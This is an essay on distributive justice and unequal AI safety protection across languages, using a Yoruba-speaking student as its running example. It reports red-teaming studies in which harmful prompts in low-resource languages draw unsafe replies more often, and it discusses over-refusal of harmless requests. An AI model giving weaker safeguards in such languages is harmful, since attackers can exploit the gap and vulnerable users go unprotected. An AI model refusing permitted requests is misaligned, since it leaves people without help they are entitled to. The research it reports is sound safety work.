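# Unequal AI safety protection across languages as a problem of distributive justice

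## What AI safety protection is and why language affects it

AI safety protection is the training, filters, testing and human review that keep a language model from giving harmful replies. Companies do most of this work in English and then offer the model in other languages, where the protection is sometimes weaker. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief by an industry body of large AI developers on weapons and hacking risks, notes that safety training can work less well outside English, particularly in languages with little data. Some models are about as safe in other languages as in English, though, and a few are least safe in English. Where a difference exists, whether it is unfair is a question of distributive justice, the part of political philosophy about how people should share benefits and burdens.

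Suppose a student in Ibadan, in south-western Nigeria, tells a chatbot in English that she has been hurting herself and is afraid of doing worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models describes the kind of reply a developer wants. The model should show care and direct her to a helpline, a mental health professional, or a friend or relative she trusts. It may ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide, and it should not agree that self-harm works as a way of coping.

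Then she sends the same message in Yoruba, a language of about 42 million speakers in Nigeria, Benin and Togo. She may get an equally good reply, or a kind but clumsy one with the number of a helpline she can't call. The model may read an idiom for despair as a complaint about tiredness and recommend more sleep, or it may fail altogether. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests in Yoruba to six models. One of them, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes just repeated the request word for word.

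She may also have few other places to get help. According to *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026), routine mental-health screening in Nigeria is limited, stigma discourages people from talking about their symptoms, and many lack the clinical vocabulary for what they feel. Someone in that position will probably write in everyday idiom, which is hard for a model trained mostly on English to interpret.

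### Where English enters each layer

The good English reply comes out of several layers of work, and language affects every one of them.

Developers start with the training data. Anthropic cleans the text it collects by removing duplicates and by classification, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a filtering pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information. To filter out abusive or dangerous text, a developer needs a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Such examples are scarce in Yoruba. Anyanwu and colleagues report that existing harm classifiers do substantially worse on content in African languages than in English, so a filter presumably misses more harmful Yoruba text and discards more harmless text. The shortage of Yoruba text overall is probably a bigger problem, because a model that has seen little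 of a language understands it less well, and every later layer of protection depends on that understanding.

Once a model can produce fluent text, the developer trains it to refuse some requests and redirect others. People write good replies for the model to imitate, or they compare several replies and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that most such methods are designed for English and need large annotated datasets, which most languages don't have. Developers therefore rely on safety training in English carrying over to other languages. A model that has learned to treat a suicidal message carefully in English should do the same in Yoruba if its internal representations of the two messages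 are similar. How well this works varies by model and language. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested one Google model and found that it refused about 90 percent of harmful prompts in English and 35 to 55 percent in West African languages, though the test used only 14 prompts.

Other safeguards operate outside the trained model. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a combination of training and product measures for handling conversations about self-harm. One of these measures is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. In simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60 percent of the time on its own and 94 percent of the time with the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat product. The margins of error are wide but don't overlap. Someone who uses the same model through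 another company's app gets only the instructions that company wrote.

Developers also run separate classifiers that check messages or replies and can block them. A good multilingual score can give a misleading impression of how well these classifiers work across languages. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models that classify content according to a written policy, and reports results in 14 languages. But those results come from a general-knowledge exam in a chat setting, and OpenAI notes that they don't directly assess content classification. They are little evidence of whether the classifier would identify a Yoruba message from someone in danger.

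Before release, developers test the whole model. Anthropic sent Claude Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It also ran a knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba. A Yoruba speaker can therefore learn from Anthropic's model card that the model does well on exam questions across a group of languages that includes hers, but the standard test of harmful requests did not cover Yoruba. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports "Multilingual Safety" as one combined figure for the change since the previous model, so speakers cannot tell how the model did in their own language.

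The topics that safety tests cover also matter. Several standard sets of harmful prompts exist only in English, and translations of them still reflect an English-speaking society's idea of what can go wrong. Anyanwu and colleagues had to write 228 of their 400 prompts for Nigeria from scratch because the existing sets did not adequately cover topics such as stereotypes between Nigerian ethnic groups or election rumors on WhatsApp.

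Finally, people review what the model writes. Anthropic's policy experts read test transcripts, and the company monitors and investigates use after release. Qualified Yoruba readers are hard to find, and Anyanwu and colleagues faced this shortage themselves. They produced the Yoruba prompts with Google Translate, had a native-speaking linguist correct them, and had only two annotators per language. A cheaper option is to have another language model judge the replies. This works at close to human level in English but becomes unreliable in any language the judging model handles badly.

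### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets for training and testing AI, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes based on the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogs and the amount of raw text, estimated from the number of Wikipedia articles in each language.

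| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri, Cherokee, Fijian | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Maltese, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
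| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 has almost no data of any kind. Class 1 has some raw text but almost no labelled data, and class 2 has a small set of labelled datasets. Class 3 has a strong web presence but too little labelled data, and class 4 has a milder shortage. Classes 0 to 2 together have 2.3 billion speakers, nearly as many as the seven languages at the top.

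A language with many speakers does not necessarily have many resources. By Joshi and colleagues' count, Dutch has around 29 million native speakers and Somali has 18 million, but Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. The catalogs listed 69 items with Dutch data and 2 with Somali. Amharic, with 22 million speakers, is in class 2 along with Maltese, which has about half a million. Javanese, Igbo and Burmese each have millions of speakers but, by Joshi and colleagues' measure, hardly any research community devoted to them.

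A language doesn't necessarily benefit from being related to a well-resourced one. Amharic and Arabic are both Semitic languages, but Joshi and colleagues cite a test of matching English sentences to their translations in which the error rate was 7.8 percent for Arabic and 60.7 percent for Amharic.

*Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), a follow-up that covers more kinds of resources, found that data and technology concentrate in languages with both many speakers and institutional standing, while small and endangered languages mostly get none. Having many speakers helps, but a language also seems to need schools, courts or a publishing industry.

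The classes are also rough. Joshi and colleagues count each dataset as one unit, whatever its size. Wikipedia is an imperfect proxy for human-written text; a bot wrote most of the articles in Cebuano, for example, a class 3 language. The counts also date from 2020, before today's chatbots.

### Four ways to be worse off

In Yoruba, the student in Ibadan could fare worse in four different ways.

She could get an unsafe reply that encourages her or gives her dangerous advice. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an example from Hausa, another large Nigerian language, in which a model presented toxic local products as safe for people. The protection gap is the difference between a model's rate of unsafe replies in a given language and its rate in English.

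She could run into over-refusal, where the model refuses or hedges on a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. If she asks how to look after a friend who self-harms and the model stops at the mention of self-harm, nobody is safer. She could also get a poorer answer, one that is less accurate, less useful, or written in stiff, half-translated Yoruba. "Output quality varies by language," according to Anthropic's card. She could also pay more, since companies commonly charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the same sentence often takes more tokens in languages other than English. The service gap covers these last two problems, which concern the quality, usefulness or price of replies to harmless requests.

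The four are worth keeping apart because they can move in opposite directions. A developer who trains a model to refuse more readily in Yoruba will probably reduce unsafe replies but increase over-refusals. A model can also seem safe only because it is incompetent. To detect this, Anyanwu and colleagues had native speakers score every reply separately for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Qwen3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave harmful replies to only 1 percent of the Yoruba prompts, the lowest rate of the six models, but it understood only 8 percent of them.

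A model that doesn't understand a request to write hate speech at least does no harm, but its failure to understand the student's message is itself the problem. A test made up only of malicious requests would score both failures as safe.

### What safety researchers study

The research behind these safeguards also leans toward English. To measure how far, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, collected nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. The papers dated from 2020 to 2024 and came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. The researchers read and coded the papers by hand, and dropped the roughly 28 percent that were unrelated to the safety of language models.

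For the rest, they recorded the topic and every language studied. Where a paper didn't name its languages, they looked up its datasets. They then sorted the papers into three groups: English only, one language other than English, and two or more languages. On batches that two people coded independently, average agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 (1 is perfect), depending on the item.

English-only papers outnumbered the others every year, and their lead grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Work on other languages also grew, but more slowly in absolute terms. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as many papers as English. Since Chinese has plenty of data, this suggests that something other than a data shortage contributes to the gap.

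Most other languages appeared only in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans appeared in a single paper, which covered about 30 languages and so could include little about how people insult, threaten or ask for help in Afrikaans. The imbalance was greatest in research on safety training and on ways to bypass safeguards. Papers on a single non-English language were also 46 percent more likely than English-only papers to appear at a workshop, which is usually less prestigious than the main conference.

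Of the English-only papers, 50.6 percent never named the language studied, while every paper on other languages did. When a paper doesn't name the language, readers could easily mistake a result about English for one about language models in general.

Yong and colleagues also reviewed the 24 top models on a popular public leaderboard that had published system reports. Of these, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 had reports that described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Some of the other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

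The survey is biased in both directions. Its venues, all run by this society, were chosen because they were expected to have more linguistic variety than the big machine-learning conferences, so the field as a whole is probably more English than the survey's numbers suggest. But a search for "safe" and "safety" will miss a paper on hate speech in Arabic that uses neither word. The number of papers also doesn't measure how safe people are. A model could protect Yoruba speakers well because its English training transferred, even if there were no papers on Yoruba.

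### What a theory of justice has to settle

Suppose the student does get worse protection in Yoruba than in English. To judge whether this wrongs her, a theorist of distributive justice has to answer four questions.

The good being distributed could be the developer's effort, measured in hours of testing or numbers of labelled examples, or the result, measured by the rate of unsafe replies. Equal effort would probably leave unequal results, because Yoruba starts with much less text than English. Anyone comparing protection across languages must also decide whether to count over-refusals, weak answers and higher prices together with unsafe replies or separately.

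Safety protection could be distributed among individual users or among whole language communities. The choice matters for someone like the student, who can switch to English when her neighbor can't. A bad reply can also hurt people who aren't users. If a model writes an ethnic slur in Nigerian Pidgin for one person, the harm falls on others who may never have opened a chatbot.

Safety protection could be distributed by several rules. Everyone might be due the same level of protection, or everyone might be due enough. The next hour of work might go to whoever is worst off now, or to wherever it prevents the most harm in total. These last two rules can lead to very different choices when the worst-off people speak a language with few speakers.

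The duty to provide AI safety protection might fall on the company that trained the model, the company that put it in an app and sold it in Nigeria, the governments of the countries where people use it, or nobody.

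## The case for equal protection in every language

One answer to these questions is that whoever offers a model to the public owes all its users the same protection, whatever language they write in. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody chooses their first language.
2. Everyone has a basic interest in protection from harm.
3. The same provider offers the same product to speakers of every language.
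4. A provider that protects some users of a product less than others, in a matter of basic interest and because of something they did not choose, needs a justification that those users could accept.

A provider whose model protects Yoruba speakers less than English speakers therefore owes the Yoruba speakers such a justification, and wrongs them if it has none. This is only a presumption in favor of equal protection, which a good enough reason could defeat.

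The reasoning comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the starting point for most later work on distributive justice, and from two books on language policy, Van Parijs's *Linguistic justice for Europe and for the World* (2011) and Patten's *Equal Recognition* (2014). None of the three theorists was writing about chatbots, so each step in applying their theories to AI needs checking.

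### From Rawls to AI systems

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy in it. One principle he thinks they would choose is fair equality of opportunity, under which people of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects, whatever their race, sex, class or other accidents of birth. To satisfy this principle, society has to offset the effects of these features. It isn't enough for employers to ignore them when hiring, because by then they have already affected who went to a good school.

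A first language is an accident of birth. Someone asked to agree that developers should protect English speakers first, without knowing what her first language would be, would probably want a good reason, because she might turn out to speak a low-resource language.

Rawls applied his principles only to what he called the basic structure of society: the constitution, the legal forms of property, the organization of the economy, and the family. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022), a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, considers whether a language model belongs on that list. Gabriel starts by observing that major institutions now consist partly of technology. Courts use risk scores to decide on bail, and welfare agencies and lenders use algorithms to decide who qualifies.

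Rawls gives two grounds for applying principles of justice to a practice. One is that, without regulation, many separate choices would add up to inequalities that threaten people's standing as equals. The other is that the practice profoundly affects people's life chances. Gabriel argues that AI used in courts, welfare and credit now meets both conditions, so the principles apply to it as they would to those institutions themselves.

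A company's private goals are therefore not enough to justify using AI in these settings, so a developer could not defend weaker protection in Yoruba by saying that the Yoruba market is small. Developers also have a duty to test their systems before release and to explain in nontechnical terms how well they perform. A developer that has never tested its model with harmful requests in Yoruba cannot tell Yoruba speakers how well the model handles them.

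A general chatbot is a harder case. Gabriel thinks that many systems outside the major institutions have profound effects on people, but he finds it less clear that they meet the first condition, and he calls attempts to extend the principles to them "somewhat inconclusive". A weaker requirement still applies. Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure, but he held that they must be compatible with just institutions, and Gabriel says the same of publicly deployed AI. The Rawlsian argument is therefore fairly strong when a Nigerian hospital uses a model to screen patients, and weaker when the student in Ibadan uses a chatbot on her phone. Rawls also built his theory for a single society, and philosophers disagree about whether such duties apply across borders.

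Another gap is that fair equality of opportunity concerns access to jobs and positions. If a chatbot tells a student who is thinking about suicide to get more sleep, she has received bad advice but hasn't lost a job or position. The principle gives a reason to object when unchosen features determine how people fare. It doesn't by itself show that people must have equal protection from bad advice, so the second premise has to establish this.

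### Van Parijs and Patten on language

A developer cannot stay neutral by ignoring language, for much the same reason that a state cannot. In *Van Parijsian linguistic justice*, De Schutter and Robichaud quote the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who points out that a court can replace religious oaths with secular ones but cannot replace English with no language at all. The people who write a developer's safety examples and judge its model's replies also have to work in some language, and speakers of that language benefit first.

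Van Parijs distinguishes three ways in which the dominance of one language can be unjust, each with its own idea of what justice requires.

Under fair cooperation, people who benefit from a common language should share the cost of creating it. Native English speakers can now talk to people all over the world because those people spent years learning English, yet native speakers pay nothing for this. According to Stojanović's review of *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World*, Van Parijs wants costs to be proportional to benefits, so native English speakers would pay about half the cost of everyone else's learning.

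Equal opportunity is a concern here because a person's native language has become an asset of very unequal value. This idea fits AI safety best. If a model handles a message about self-harm well in English but badly in Yoruba, people born into English-speaking families have one more advantage.

Equal esteem concerns respect. When a society gives one language a superior function, speakers of other languages may reasonably feel that it ranks them lower. Rawls called self-respect "perhaps the most important primary good", and primary goods are things people need whatever their plans in life. Van Parijs's remedy is to let each language be the official one in its own territory. This remedy has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot, which has no territory.

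Patten's theory is about fair treatment by the state. Patten does not argue that a culture's decline is bad in itself, as Boran explains in a review of *Equal Recognition*. A minority's complaint is that a state which ought to be neutral among its citizens' ways of life has supported some cultures more than others. According to Shorten and Morales-Gálvez (2026), in *Equality Amongst Speakers of English*, this neutrality means that every officially recognized language gets support in proportion to its number of speakers.

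Patten's rule supports equal protection less than it first seems to. Suppose a developer writes 10,000 test prompts for the 42 million speakers of Yoruba. At the same rate per speaker, it would write about 120 for the half a million speakers of Maltese. This would be equal treatment by Patten's standard, but Maltese speakers would probably still get more unsafe replies. The political philosopher Helder De Schutter proposes instead that all official languages should have the same services however many people speak them. He points out that an equal share per head may be too little to run a school or a television station. Equal rates of unsafe replies would require something closer to De Schutter's rule, which costs more per person in small languages.

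A 2022 article, *Linguistic justice as a framework*, applies these ideas to language technology. It defines linguistic justice as equitable access to social and political life regardless of language, and proposes examining tools and their datasets from the standpoint of both minority-language and majority-language users. It lists three ways a tool can fail: by not offering information or services in the user's chosen language, by performing worse for some groups, and by spreading harmful stereotypes about them. A model that gives unsafe replies more often in Yoruba fails in the second way, and one that repeats slurs between Nigerian ethnic groups fails in the third. The framework helps identify inequalities, but deciding which of them are unjust still takes an argument like the one above.

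### Pressure on the premises

The premise that nobody chooses a first language is hard to deny, but people often choose which language to write in. The student can write to the model in English or Yoruba. Strictly, the premise should be about the languages in which a person can say what she means, which are fewer than the languages she knows.

The claim about protection from harm is most plausible when the user herself is at risk, as with self-harm or medical advice. Much safety work protects other people instead. When a model refuses to help with a weapon, it protects anyone the weapon might have hurt, whatever language they speak, so if the refusal fails in Yoruba, English speakers are in danger too. Such a failure is serious, but it is not mainly a case of Yoruba speakers getting less than their share of protection.

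A developer could challenge the third premise by saying that it sells an English product that happens to produce some Yoruba. Marassi, Patwardhan and Gargiulo offer a way to answer this in *Can Justice be a measurable value for AI?* They follow the economist Amartya Sen, who holds that justice concerns what people can actually do with a resource. In their example, a blind person who buys a computer that doesn't work with a screen reader gets only a "false opportunity" to use the internet.

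A chatbot that writes passable Yoruba but misses an idiom for despair is arguably worse, because the student may never discover the failure, whereas the blind buyer discovers it at once. The developer could warn users that it has not tested the model's safety in Yoruba. This would correct the false impression of safety and help people who can switch languages, but it would do little for those who can't.

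Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, because developers have several possible justifications. They could argue that safety training in English partly carries over to Yoruba, so that work on English is also the quickest way to help Yoruba speakers. The student could accept this if it were true, and researchers can test it. Developers could also argue that a weakly protected model is better than none. But Gabriel argues that a technology fails a key requirement of justice if it leaves the most disadvantaged worse off in absolute terms, whatever its other benefits. The second justification therefore depends on whether Yoruba speakers are better off with the model than without it, which a developer can't know without checking.

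The argument also applies when English speakers are the less protected group. Some models give unsafe replies most often in English, and English speakers did not choose their first language either, so the providers of those models owe them a justification. A principle of equal protection does not depend on who was worse off before, though this may seem odd to someone whose real concern is that speakers of African languages have long been badly served.

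### "They can learn English"

If models are safest in English, people could learn English, as many in Nigeria already have. Van Parijs, who wants English to spread faster, might seem to agree. A common language gives people a cheap way to communicate and organize across borders, and Van Parijs argues that poor people need one to lobby and campaign internationally as rich people already do.

But in Van Parijs's scheme, English speakers help to pay. His book considers a tax on English-speaking countries, and *Linguistic justice and global English* (Soler and Morales-Gálvez, 2022) describes two other measures, English immersion schools and free access for everyone to films and programs made in English. In an earlier article, *Tackling the Anglophones' free ride*, Van Parijs puts more hope in free use of English material on the web than in any tax. A developer that tells Yoruba speakers to learn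 English and contributes nothing is following only the part of the proposal that suits it.

Whether English speakers owe anything on these grounds is disputed. Van Parijs compares them to someone who shares a house with a very tidy father-in-law and never has to dust. *On the Permissibility of Free-Riding on the Global Lingua Franca* (Harb 2021) rejects the comparison because the father-in-law likes a clean house and would dust anyway. Harb argues that benefiting without contributing is unfair only when other people have followed shared rules, out of a sense of duty, to produce the benefit. Most people learn English to get a job or study abroad, so on this view native speakers take no unfair advantage of them.

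This seems a good reply to the argument from fair cooperation, but it doesn't affect the argument from equal opportunity, which doesn't assume that English speakers took advantage of anyone. The student's neighbor, who speaks only Yoruba, can complain about weaker protection even if no English speaker has gained from anyone's effort.

Learning English is also a lot to ask. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez cite a common estimate that it takes about 10,000 hours, or two hours a day for nearly 14 years, and someone who is in danger tonight needs help long before then.

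Soler and Morales-Gálvez add that the people left behind would be worse off than before. Immersion schools help children, but as more children grow up with English, older people who missed those schools are shut out of more jobs. AI safety could follow a similar pattern. As Yoruba speakers switch to English, the developer has less reason to improve its model's Yoruba, and the people who still rely on Yoruba are likely to be older, poorer and less schooled.

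Even someone who has learned English may not get the same protection. Shorten and Morales-Gálvez note that a smaller vocabulary and less familiarity with idiom tire and frustrate second-language speakers and make misunderstandings more likely. They doubt that many people ever feel fully at home in a second language. This hardly matters when booking a flight, but it could matter a great deal when someone is trying to say how bad she feels. Varieties of English also differ in standing. Soler and Morales-Gálvez cite an observation that the English that brings prestige in an African city may mark the same speaker as a lower-class migrant in London. A model trained mostly on American and British text may well misread Nigerian English, though that would need testing.

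The objection also assumes that English will keep spreading until nearly everyone speaks it. *Considerations on English as a Global Lingua Franca* disputes this and finds little justification for artificially speeding up its spread.

The objection partly succeeds. A student who is equally comfortable in both languages and knows that the model is safer in English loses little by switching, so her complaint is weaker than her neighbor's. In a later essay, *Linguistic Justice*, Van Parijs also warns that an inequality between languages is not necessarily an injustice, and that even a real linguistic injustice may be an acceptable side effect of pursuing social justice more broadly. A developer could try to rely on this argument, but it would have to identify the broader gain in social justice and show that Yoruba speakers share in it.

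### Equality by protecting English speakers less

Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful prompts in English and 45 percent in Yoruba, similar to what Faruna found in one Google model. Its developer could make protection equal by weakening the English safeguards until they also stop only 45 percent. That would put people in Leeds in more danger without making anyone in Ibadan safer. If justice requires equality, this change seems to be an improvement in at least one respect, which is hard to believe. This is the levelling-down objection, which Derek Parfit made famous in the 1990s.

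No developer is likely to do quite that, but a company under pressure to close the gap could have its model answer every Yoruba message with a request to write in English. Its rate of unsafe replies in Yoruba would fall to zero at almost no cost, but the neighbor would have no service at all. A model that refused anything sensitive in Yoruba would have much the same effect. A rule based only on the difference in unsafe replies would reward both.

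Many egalitarians answer that equality is one value among several. They hold that weakening the English safeguards would make protection more equal but people less safe, and that the loss of safety matters more. That is reasonable, but it means equality alone can't settle how much protection anyone should have.

The argument from the four premises has a better answer, because it requires a justification rather than equal numbers as such. If the developer weakens its English safeguards, the user in Leeds can ask why she should be at greater risk. She couldn't accept the reply that she is now no better off than people who gain nothing from the change. The neighbor in Ibadan could likewise ask why the service now turns her away. The argument therefore favors raising protection in Yoruba over lowering it in English.

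With this answer, the argument gives no reason to remove a gap that remains after a developer has done everything it can for Yoruba. The argument is then close to the priority view, which holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, and it relies less on the value of equality itself.

Equality still matters when languages compete for the same resources. If a developer moves ten reviewers from English to Yoruba, protection in English may get slightly worse and protection in Yoruba much better. This is not levelling down, since Yoruba speakers gain. An English speaker who objects would have to explain why she should keep reviewers whom others need more.

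### Income or clean water

How equal people's protection should be depends partly on what kind of good protection is. Theories of distributive justice often take income as their model. A government can divide income and move it from one person to another, and a person with too little can receive more later.

Safety protection mostly can't be redistributed after the fact. Nobody can transfer some of an English speaker's protection to a Yoruba speaker, and money is poor compensation for advice that led someone to hurt herself. Gabriel makes a related point about AI in general, that redistributing wealth afterwards misses chances to prevent inequality when people design the system.

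Protection is more like a public water supply, where most of the cost comes from building it. Once a developer has taught a model to recognize despair in Yoruba, the model can do so for a million more speakers at little extra cost, although human review does grow with use. A small language needs nearly as much of this initial work as a large one. De Schutter's point about schools and television stations therefore applies here too, and it counts against dividing a safety budget by number of speakers. A bad reply can also hurt people who don't use chatbots, just as bad water can make people ill who never drank it.

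The comparison also affects who should control the supply. Harb imagines that the air has become toxic and that a few scientists clean it because they enjoy the challenge. Everyone can breathe, but the scientists could stop at any time, or threaten to stop unless people pay them. Harb argues that when justice requires a good, people should set up a shared scheme with public rules to provide it, so that nobody has to depend on someone else's enthusiasm. If protection in Yoruba is such a good, it isn't enough that a company currently chooses to provide it.

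The comparison with water has limits. Everyone needs water, and most households have only one supplier, while people can live without a chatbot or try another one. This difference is smaller where people have little other help, as with mental-health care in Nigeria. Water is also easier to test, because an inspector can use the same kit in every town. Judging whether a reply to a suicidal message in Yoruba is safe takes someone who knows the language and what help is available nearby.

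Water regulators set limits on lead and bacteria that the whole supply must meet, but they do not usually try to give every household equally pure water. A family whose water is well within the limits has little to complain about if another town's water is purer. If AI safety protection works the same way, speakers of every language have a strong claim to adequate protection, but a much weaker claim to the same protection English speakers get.

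## The case for a guaranteed minimum, with the rest allocated by need or numbers

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and no developer can give all of them the attention that English gets. A modest safety test in every language, with 400 prompts and two native-speaking reviewers for each, would take 2.8 million prompts and 14,000 reviewers, and the developer would have to repeat it for each new model. On one view of justice, developers should therefore guarantee speakers of every language a decent minimum of protection rather than equal protection, then use their remaining resources where people need them most or where they help the most people.

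Supporters of a guaranteed minimum argue that equality isn't what matters, as well as that it costs too much. The argument from cost isn't enough by itself, since a goal can be right even when it is unaffordable. Philosophers have argued against equality in income and welfare generally in two ways. Defenders of the sufficiency view hold that justice requires everyone to reach an adequate minimum, and that inequality above it matters less or not at all. Defenders of the priority view hold that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is.

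### Enough protection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the sufficiency view in "Equality as a Moral Ideal", an attack on the idea that people should have equal incomes. He argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough. According to *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016), "enough" means a level at which someone can reasonably be content. That level doesn't depend on what others have, and it can vary with a person's aims and circumstances.

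On this view, a student in Ibadan who writes to a model in Yoruba about suicide has a complaint if the reply advises her to get more sleep. If the reply addresses the danger and includes a working crisis line number, she has enough, and she has no complaint merely because a student in Leeds gets a better-written reply in English.

The sufficiency view can also require more than equality does, because what counts as "enough" varies with circumstances. After a bad reply, the student in Leeds can ring a free helpline or see a doctor, but the student in Ibadan may have neither option. A rate of unsafe replies that is tolerable in English could therefore be too high in Yoruba.

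The 2016 article finds critical problems in Frankfurt's own arguments for the doctrine, but others have defended it on different grounds. Benbaji states the basic idea cautiously in *Sufficiency or Priority?*: there is a special level of well-being, and someone below it has at least some priority over someone above it. It is harder to say how much priority, and people who don't believe in such a level face the same question.

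### Priority to the worse off

Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) explains the priority view by comparing the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, an unsafe reply in Yoruba is just as bad for a student who receives it whether or not the model does better in English, so the priority view gives no reason to weaken the English safeguards.

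Utilitarians, who want the greatest total benefit, also tend to favor the badly off, but only because a little help usually goes further with them. Parfit's priority view favors the badly off even when they are harder to help. Suppose an hour of safety work achieves less in a low-resource language such as Yoruba than in French because there is so little text to build on. A utilitarian will choose French, while someone who accepts the priority view may still choose Yoruba.

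Unlike Rawls's principles, the priority view applies across borders without further argument. Parfit imagines a world in which two populations don't know about each other, and points out that the worse-off population has the same claim to help as it would if the two were neighbors.

Parfit does not say how much more a benefit to the worse off should count. He thinks a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh it, and that we can only use our judgement about where that happens. It is also unclear whether the worse off are the people whose lives are worst as a whole, those who are worst off at the moment, or those with the most urgent needs. Speaking a low-resource language is at best a rough sign of being badly off, since a wealthy banker in Lagos who writes in fluent English that he is thinking about suicide is in more danger than a poor farmer who wants help with a letter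 in Yoruba.

In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) raises a different problem: large numbers of well-off people can outweigh a few who are suffering. In his example, ten people are at welfare level 1 and 15,000 are at level 98. Someone can either relieve the pain of the ten, raising each by 50 points, or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate worth one point. Crisp weights the points so that the step from 1 to 2 counts 100, the next step counts 99, and so on down to 1. The pain relief then totals 37,750 and the chocolates 45,000. Even with steeper weights, enough chocolates would still outweigh the pain relief. Since some chatbots have hundreds of millions of users who write in English, a developer who applied the priority view this way could make small improvements to English replies while its model failed people in danger who write in a language with few speakers.

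Giving the worst-off person absolute priority avoids this problem but creates the opposite one. Crisp imagines one person in serious pain and 1,000 others in pain almost as serious. Absolute priority would require giving the first person a chocolate rather than relieving the pain of the other 1,000.

Crisp also doubts that being worse off always matters. In his Beverly Hills case, someone can give fine wine either to ten rich people or to 10,000 super-rich people. Crisp sees no reason to favor the merely rich, even if the groups were the same size, and concludes that priority stops once people are doing well enough. Temkin (2003), replying to Crisp in *Egalitarianism Defended*, notes that the case threatens egalitarianism as well as the priority view, and tries to answer it.

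Crisp's own proposal sets a threshold and gives priority to people below it, based on whom an impartial and compassionate observer would want to help. These people come first whenever the benefit to them is more than trivial. Among them, a benefit counts for more the worse off they are, the more of them there are, and the larger it is. Above the threshold nobody has priority, and Crisp suggests that one could aim for the greatest total benefit.

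This is close to a guaranteed minimum for every language, with the rest allocated by numbers. Its drawback, which Crisp accepts, is that if the threshold is 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 comes before raising a whole group from 26 to 100. A developer would have to put any real improvement for Yoruba speakers below the minimum before every improvement for the far more numerous people above it. Benbaji's "at least some priority" is easier to accept, but it leaves the developer to decide how much priority to give.

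### The industry's minimum safety floor

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes something like this scheme in a July 2026 brief. It notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages and that no program can cover every language in full depth. It suggests that developers may need three tiers. High-priority languages would get full coverage, a further group would get basic coverage, and low-resource languages would get "a minimum safety floor" and some targeted research.

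The brief is about testing whether models give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or with serious cyberattacks, not about everyday user protection. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing deliberate attempts to get round safeguards in more languages than ordinary use would justify, because attackers can use any language. That reason for a floor doesn't apply to messages about self-harm, so a developer could meet a floor for weapons and still fail to protect the student in Ibadan.

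The brief lists four criteria for the top tier: number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and the availability of resources. The last criterion is practical but probably favors languages that already have plenty of data. The brief doesn't specify how high the minimum should be or who sets it. Frontier Model Forum also recommends reporting results for each language separately, which any minimum would depend on.

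### One budget and three languages

A hypothetical example helps show where the rules disagree. A model has users in three languages, each user sends it one risky request, and the developer has enough money to improve protection in only one language.

| Language | Users | Unsafe replies now | Unsafe replies if the money goes here | Unsafe replies avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 500 million | 2% | 1.5% | 2.5 million |
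| B | 100 million | 6% | 3% | 3.0 million |
| C | 5 million | 20% | 8% | 0.6 million |

A developer who wants to prevent the most harm should choose B. Maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off as well off as possible, leads to C, because C's users face the greatest risk and neither of the other options helps them. A 10 percent ceiling on unsafe replies also leads to C, the only language above it. None of these rules leads to A, even though A accounts for 10 million of the 17 million unsafe replies, because the money achieves relatively little there.

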